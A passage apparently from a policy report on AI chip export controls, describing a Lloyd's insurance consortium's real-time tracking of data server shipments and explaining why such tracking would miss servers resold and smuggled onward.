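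Insurers have already started tracking AI servers for another purpose. In June 2026 the Helix Consortium, a group of insurers at Lloyd's of London, began covering data servers against loss in transit (Insurance Journal, 2026). It covers shipments worth up to $75 million and goods in storage worth up to $25 million. The tracking company Overhaul follows each shipment in real time and raises an alert if the shipment leaves its route or stops without authorisation. Ten other Lloyd's syndicates back the lead insurer, Navium (Global Reinsurance, 2026).

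The 9,600 used A100s on eBay, with a total asking price of $59.7 million, would fit within the transit limit but not the storage limit. The tracking would also cover the time when the chips are switched off and can't respond to a landmark. Owners accept the tracking because the consortium aims to offer them lower premiums and because they want to recover stolen servers.

But the record belongs to private companies, covers only shippers that choose to buy the insurance, and tracks the cargo rather than the chips inside it. It is also designed to detect theft, and a smuggler who has bought the servers owns them. If a company in Malaysia received 200 insured servers and sent them on to China a month later without insurance, Overhaul's records would show a delivery without incident.
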